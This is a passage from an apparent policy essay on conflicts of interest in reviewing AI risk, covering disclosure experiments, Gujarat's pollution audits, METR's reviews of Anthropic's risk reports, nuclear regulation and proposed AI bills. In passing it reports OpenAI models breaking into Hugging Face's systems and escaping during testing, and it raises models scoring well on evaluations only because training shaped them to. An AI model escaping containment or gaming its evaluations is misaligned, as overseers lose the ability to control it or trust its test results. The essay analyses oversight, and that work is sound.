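Their experiment involved 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University. Some were "estimators", who guessed how much money was in six jars of coins and saw each jar for only about ten seconds from a few feet away. The others were "advisors", who could examine the jars closely and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses, as did the advisors in one group. In the other two groups, advisors earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and only one of those groups had this printed in large type beneath the advice. The results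 are in Cain's doctoral dissertation, which has the same title.

| Advisor's situation | Average value suggested |
|---|---|
| No conflict of interest | $16.48 |
| Conflict, not disclosed | $20.16 |
| Conflict, disclosed | $24.16 |
| *True average value* | *$18.16* |

Advisors also gave their honest estimates in private and earned money if these were accurate. Those with an undisclosed conflict suggested values $3.32 above their own estimates. When the conflict was disclosed, the gap was more than $7. Estimators did not discount the advice enough to make up for the larger gap, so disclosure left them with less money and their advisors with more.

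*The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes two likely reasons why disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice more biased. Advisors may exaggerate because they expect the listener to discount what they say. They may also feel that it is fair to push their own interests once the listener has been warned. The second explanation has better support. In a later experiment, people judged misleading advice less unethical when a disclosure came first. Evidence for deliberate exaggeration was mixed, since a smaller group of advisors became more restrained for fear that the listener would dismiss an extreme claim.

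Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, found similar results with house prices instead of coins. Sah repeated that study in 2019 and again found that disclosure made the advice more biased. She found little or no effect on how people used the advice. When she combined her data with the original results, however, she found that people who received the advice lost money because of the disclosure.

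In other experiments, disclosure worked better when people could punish biased advisors or learn from many rounds of feedback, and Sah found that in some settings advisors who had to disclose became less biased. But Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that the favourable experiments often make it unrealistically clear that the advisor is lying on purpose. They point out that bias in medicine is often unintentional. The same is probably true of AI safety, where a reviewer who sincerely believes that a model is safe has no deception to admit or hold back.

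The coin-jar experiment is a limited guide because its advisors were strangers to the estimators and had no professional reputation to protect. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (Deck and Tracy), a later coin-jar experiment, advisors did have reputations to protect, and mandatory disclosure could still make matters worse. An AI company's reviewers work with the same colleagues for years, which may restrain them, but it may take a long time to find out whether their advice was good.

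Disclosure can also make bad advice harder to refuse. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which people chose between two dice games, one clearly worse. Some had an advisor who recommended the worse game and would profit if they picked it. Of those who did not know about the advisor's interest, 52 per cent followed the advice. When the advisor disclosed the interest, 81 per cent did, although they trusted the advice less. These people felt awkward about implying that the advisor was corrupt, or about refusing to help now that both knew what the advisor wanted.

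A director who hears "I own $5 million in shares, and I think this model is safe" may feel the same awkwardness, particularly if she likes the reviewer. In the experiments, people resisted bad advice better when a third party disclosed the conflict, when they could decide in private, and when they had time to think before deciding. With little effort, a board could have its secretary circulate a list of the reviewers' holdings, discuss the report without the reviewers present, and vote a few days later.

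Such a list would be more useful if it gave amounts and dates. Readers already know that AI staff own shares, so saying only that adds almost nothing. It would help to know, for example, that the main author of a risk report had $200,000 in shares while a colleague who disagreed with her had $20 million, or that one of them could sell a third of their shares the following week.

The people who decide what to do about disclosures can have conflicts of interest too. Bruton and Sacco found in an experiment that people who review other researchers' financial conflicts tend to be swayed by their own interests or their institution's. At an AI company, the lawyers and managers judging whether a reviewer's stake is too large would probably own shares themselves.

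In the 2011 research, people gave less weight to conflicted advice when they also had a second opinion from someone without a conflict. Even then, according to Loewenstein and colleagues, disclosure seemed to work only if the listener knew which advisor was conflicted and which was not, the conflicted advice was visibly biased, and both opinions arrived at the same time. Anthropic's policy does not yet meet the last condition. When the company uses outside reviewers, they receive a risk report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so the directors will usually have read the insiders' view first. The company says it will try to have the outside review finished before the directors and trustees consider the report.

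## Outside evaluators, auditors and regulators

Anthropic does not let outside reviewers of its risk reports own a stake in the company, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But a reviewer can still depend on the company for income. Suppose an evaluation firm earns $10 million a year from an AI company, and a damning report would cut its chance of keeping the contract from 90 to 60 per cent. On average, the report would cost the firm $3 million of next year's income, as much as the employee in the earlier examples stood to lose on her shares.

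A non-profit evaluator that charges nothing still needs the company to give it access to its models. If it loses that access, it can't test the next model, and it may also lose the staff and donors the access attracted. An outside reviewer's independence therefore depends largely on who appoints it, who pays it, and who can stop the work when the findings are bad.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

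The best evidence on how auditors are appointed and paid comes from Gujarat, a state in western India. Gujarat requires its more polluting industrial plants to submit an environmental audit every year, and each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of an alternative, run with the state's pollution regulator. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to the new system, while the other 240 kept the old one.

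Under the new system, the plants no longer chose their auditors, who were assigned at random. A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee, large enough to cover proper measurements. Engineers then repeated a random sample of the readings at some of the plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

Auditors under the old system reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust). The engineers' measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, low enough for a plant to pass but not low enough to look suspicious. The new system made auditors about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant had complied.

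The plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. If emissions followed a bell curve, that would move a plant from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

Some auditors in Gujarat worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully when the plant had not hired them. So the old system did not fail only because dishonest people went into auditing. Moore's experiments with accountants and agents had found that people favour whoever they work for, and the effect in Gujarat was far larger.

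The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each one contributed. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) comes closer to isolating the effect of who pays. In the early 1970s the rating agency Moody's charged the companies whose bonds it rated, while Standard & Poor's still charged investors. Moody's gave higher ratings to the same bonds. After Standard & Poor's began charging the companies too, in 1974, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

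An AI evaluation scheme could copy most of the Gujarat reforms. Companies could pay a compulsory levy into a common fund, and an independent body could draw each model's evaluator by lot from a list of qualified organisations. With five organisations on the list, each would have a one in five chance of being assigned the same company next year, whatever it reported this year. A levy of 0.1 per cent on a company with $50 billion of revenue would raise $50 million, enough for 100 evaluators at $500,000 each. A second team could rerun a random fifth of the tests. If an evaluator had falsified ten results, the chance that none of them would be rerun is 11 per cent (0.8 to the power of 10).

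The repeat measurements are the hardest part to copy for AI, because they depend on a true reading that a second engineer can take from the same chimney. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is no settled method yet for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A company's models may score well on tests of their behaviour only because training taught them to do well on those tests. Repeat tests could catch an evaluator who misreported a score, but not one who drew too hopeful a conclusion from it.

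Someone also has to act on honest reports. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) describes a companion experiment in which Gujarat's regulator inspected a random group of plants about twice as often. Compliance barely improved, because the extra visits mostly turned up violations too small for the regulator to punish.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. Its October 2026 review concerned misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, had argued that this danger was low because the models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm from any remaining misalignment. The report also included a review of the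 assessment written by Claude, which is Anthropic's own model and so not an outside reviewer.

For METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review but did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing the company's comments but kept its conclusions.

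METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk as of July. METR based this mainly on its view that the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and gave much less weight to the company's safeguards or alignment training. That reason is hard for a company to keep relying on, since it intends each new model to be more capable than the last.

The review called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR also doubted that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk, so a finding of low risk offers limited reassurance. For example, suppose someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the risk is high, and that the methods return "low" 95 per cent of the time when the risk is low and 70 per cent of the time when it is high. A "low" result should reduce her estimate only to about 16 per cent.

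Anthropic withheld some examples from the public version of its report. Seeing them in the internal version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful outsider who had read only the public version would probably have been too reassured, and METR could correct that impression.

On 5 November, METR released two further publications about the danger of AI speeding up AI research. It had much more access this time, including to extensive internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had revised its threshold for automated AI research since its previous risk report, and a company that sets and revises its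 own thresholds has some control over when a warning is triggered.

The greater access came with heavier redaction. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable concern, and arguably a safety concern too. METR could publish its main conclusions freely and say where they depended on redacted material. But much of that material had more than one plausible interpretation, and readers had to trust METR's judgement about which was better because they could not check for themselves.

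Cotra worries that safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on judgements like these. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, told the news site TechCrunch that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

A veto over publication can mislead the public even if the company rarely uses it. If 30 reviews in 100 are unfavourable and the company blocks half of those, readers see 70 favourable and 15 unfavourable reviews, so the favourable share rises from 70 to 82 per cent. AI companies can evidently do without a veto. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) without the right to approve it, though METR did not design that pilot to hold them robustly to account.

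### METR's money and friends

METR says that it takes no funding from the leading AI companies. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. METR accepts free use of the companies' models for research, which Gyges thinks could be worth millions of dollars. Anthropic can end this access at any time. METR told the press that it had about 35 employees, or one for every 150 at Anthropic.

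Gyges also traces some of METR's money to people who invested in Anthropic. They are the main funders of Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky used to run. Coefficient Giving funded a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and that programme gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that everyone understood where the money would end up but admits having no proof.

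The direct financial incentive from such grants is probably small. Suppose 30 per cent of METR's future income came from people whose wealth was all in Anthropic shares, and a harsh review cut the share price by 10 per cent. If those donors reduced their gifts in proportion, METR would lose 3 per cent of its income, which would hurt it much less than losing access to Anthropic.

Donors can still influence which evaluators exist. Someone who invested in Anthropic because they thought a careful company should be at the frontier will tend to fund people who find that idea sensible. An equally able group that wanted Anthropic to shut down might never raise enough to hire anyone. These funding choices can affect what the public hears even if no donor asks METR to change anything it writes.

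The problem may grow as Anthropic's wealth reaches charities. At the offer price, the shares in the company's Public Benefit Fund were worth about $70 billion. If the fund spent a thousandth of that on evaluators each year, the $70 million could pay a staff five times the size of METR's at $400,000 each. If the fund sold its Anthropic shares first, it would have no financial reason to hope for a favourable review, but the evaluators might still feel grateful to the company.

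In a passage Gyges quotes, METR acknowledges that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded before he became one of Anthropic's first trustees. In 2026 METR investigated the incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of the lead investigators is married to Christiano, who then joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. A METR spokesperson said that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. An Anthropic employee has also recently moved to METR.

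People in the field correctly reply that it has always been small and that former employees of AI companies are well suited to testing models. But Thompson would let experts with conflicts of interest take part only under sustained, independent oversight, which nobody currently provides for METR. Gyges suggests having an accounting firm publicly review METR for conflicts of interest, which would be cheap and could clear METR of suspicion.

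Gyges goes too far in suggesting that the arrangement looks like deliberate sabotage of oversight. METR often criticises Anthropic in public. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR said outright that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would have put this more gently. But none of these criticisms is known to have delayed a release, and METR has not yet had to say publicly that Anthropic should withdraw a model it is selling, which would be a much harder test of METR's independence.

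### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside large banks. Six METR staff now have desks, company computers and internal tools at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes. Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. They should be able to notice what a risk report leaves out, such as a test that staff planned and then dropped. But six people cannot watch 5,300 employees and the much larger volume of work done by AI agents, so they will depend on staff to tell them where to look.

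Bank supervisors have stronger powers than METR, and they still grew too close to the banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. His 2009 report described excessive deference to the banks and quoted one interviewee as saying, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Moving AI evaluators between companies every year or two would make such deference less likely, though each new team would spend months learning how the company works.

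Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they assess. Anthropic also uses and pays the consultancy Accenture, which is large enough to survive without the fee. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

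But Accenture also stands to earn more if customers trust Claude. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic announced a joint business group to help other firms adopt Claude, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it. Arthur Andersen was in a similar position at Enron, where in 2000 it earned slightly more from consulting and other work than from the audit. Congress responded in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act by banning auditors from selling most consulting services to the listed companies they audit, but no comparable law covers AI evaluators.

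The alternatives Curi describes also have conflicts of interest. Elon Musk suggested that AI companies in the United States and China could review each other's models. Rivals have the expertise and no wish to flatter each other, but they would profit from finding danger in a competitor's model and could learn its secrets during the review. They might instead quietly agree to be lenient with each other.

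### The Atomic Energy Commission

A 1954 law required the US Atomic Energy Commission both to encourage private companies to build nuclear power stations and to protect the public from them. Its officials owned no shares in the reactors, but their agency's success depended on the industry's growth.

The arrangement lost credibility in the early 1970s, when long public hearings on the emergency systems meant to cool an overheating reactor revealed that some of the commission's own experts doubted the systems would work as well as the commission assumed. Congress abolished the commission in 1974. It gave promotion and research to a new energy agency, now part of the Department of Energy, and licensing and safety to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which opened in January 1975.

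The split created a commission that can refuse a licence or order a reactor to close, and that isn't responsible for how many reactors the country builds. The president appoints its five members, subject to the Senate's approval, and no more than three may belong to the same party. Most of its money now comes from fees on the companies it regulates, but the fees are compulsory and the companies can't take their business elsewhere. This arrangement is similar to the central pool in Gujarat.

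After the law passed, the same regulatory staff moved over from the old commission and brought their habits and contacts with them. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, found that some of the "old promotional philosophy" still influenced the regulator.

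A case from 2001 is closer to a decision to halt. Staff at the US nuclear regulator suspected that parts of the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio had cracked, and drafted an order to shut it down for inspection by 31 December. The owner objected, and they settled on mid-February. Workers then discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The agency's inspector general later concluded that the agency had agreed to the delay largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown. The officials gave way on the timing even though they had no stake in the company and the law clearly gave them the power to act.

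Critics of the industry's slow growth make the opposite complaint, that a regulator may demand too much because it is blamed for accidents but hardly ever for power stations that nobody builds. In 2024 Congress told the commission to rewrite its mission statement so that its work would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. An AI regulator would face the same pressures. Companies would tell it about the medicines it delayed, but nobody would see the disasters it prevented.

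Separation also depends on the government not interfering with the regulator. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Hanson said the president had given no cause.

### The proposals of late 2026

The White House still prefers to let the AI industry regulate itself. An official told Curi that the leading companies "have every right, reason and ability to throttle their models" if they think the situation is so serious. Henry Papadatos, who runs the non-profit SaferAI, replied that what the companies were doing was good but depended on their goodwill.

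In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed legislation that would depend less on goodwill. Companies would have to assess their risks, allow outside testing and accept on-site evaluators. The government could block risky training, and companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build its successor. Amodei still opposes a general pause.

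Members of Congress have made their own proposals, none of which had become law by early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares the three main ones. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get the regulator's approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for harm their models unintentionally cause to others. It would also let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow.

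| Arrangement | Who appoints the reviewer | Who pays | Who can stop the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's old audits | The plant | The plant | The state regulator |
| Gujarat's experimental audits | A lottery | A central pool | The state regulator |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic, if METR agrees | METR's donors | Anthropic |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | The president and Senate | Mostly reactor owners, through compulsory fees | The commission |
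| MONITOR Act | The government | The public, unless Congress imposes fees | The regulator, by withholding approval |
| SAFE AI Act draft | The government | The public, unless Congress imposes fees | The regulator |

Amodei's plan is missing from the table because much depends on how Congress would write it. If companies could pick their evaluators from an approved list, they could favour the gentler ones, as the plants in Gujarat did. If the government chose the evaluators, the plan would look more like the SAFE AI Act. The plan is clearer and stronger than Anthropic's present arrangements on stopping the work, because people with shares would no longer be the only ones deciding whether to continue risky training.

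The MONITOR Act's approval rule has an advantage over a power to block, because a release can't go ahead until the regulator has examined it. Officials who are short of staff or nervous about a lawsuit would therefore err towards delay, whereas if they could only object, they would err towards letting unexamined releases through. But approval before release doesn't help when a model escapes during testing, as OpenAI's did. Evaluators on the premises and regulators with powers over training could catch that earlier.

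All three bills would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, which also promotes American business. In 2025 President Trump gave the department a programme to promote exports of American AI. The regulator would be in a similar position to the regulatory staff of the old Atomic Energy Commission, whose superiors also had to promote the nuclear industry. Congress could reduce the problem by giving the head of the new body a fixed term and a separate budget, or by making the body an independent agency from the start.

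Government evaluators would have career interests too. If a federal evaluator earned $190,000 and could expect about $850,000 at an AI company, she might hesitate to make enemies there. She might also be especially rigorous, to show her skill. A ban on joining AI companies for a year or two after leaving government would weaken her motive to avoid offending them.

Another difficulty is that political institutions move slowly, as Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would apply from about July 2028. Until then, evaluators inside AI companies would mostly be there at the companies' invitation.

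### Do the leading companies write the rules?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). In the classic version of this argument, the economist George Stigler wrote in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it protects them from competitors. An AI company with a stake in the outcome might sincerely believe that the safest rules are the ones it already follows.

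Compliance costs may give the leading companies an advantage. If the new rules cost every company $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 per cent of its revenue on compliance, while one with $500 million would spend 10 per cent. Congress could exempt smaller developers, or those whose models fall below some level of capability, though a small company can also build a dangerous model.

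Amodei's waiting period would also tend to preserve the companies' current ranking. If every company waits 75 days, a rival that was 90 days behind stays 90 days behind. A leader that waited alone would lose most of that lead. This makes the rule attractive to the company in front, but any company would find waiting harder to accept if its rivals didn't wait too. Chinese companies outside the agreement would gain up to 90 days each time, so the leaders have a commercial as well as a safety reason to want them included.

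Sacks's charge is easier to assess for a particular clause than for regulation in general. Anthropic drafted its own bill, which leaked in autumn 2026. Mowshowitz judged it stronger in some ways than a rival bill in Congress and weaker in others. He thought it might be no better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Calvin objected that its wording seemed intended to stop states from blocking dangerous systems, while setting an "enormously high bar" for the federal government to block one. A company that wanted to look responsible and keep control of its own releases might well have written those clauses. Amodei replied that Anthropic could have handled the draft better. All three bills in Congress would leave stronger state laws in force.
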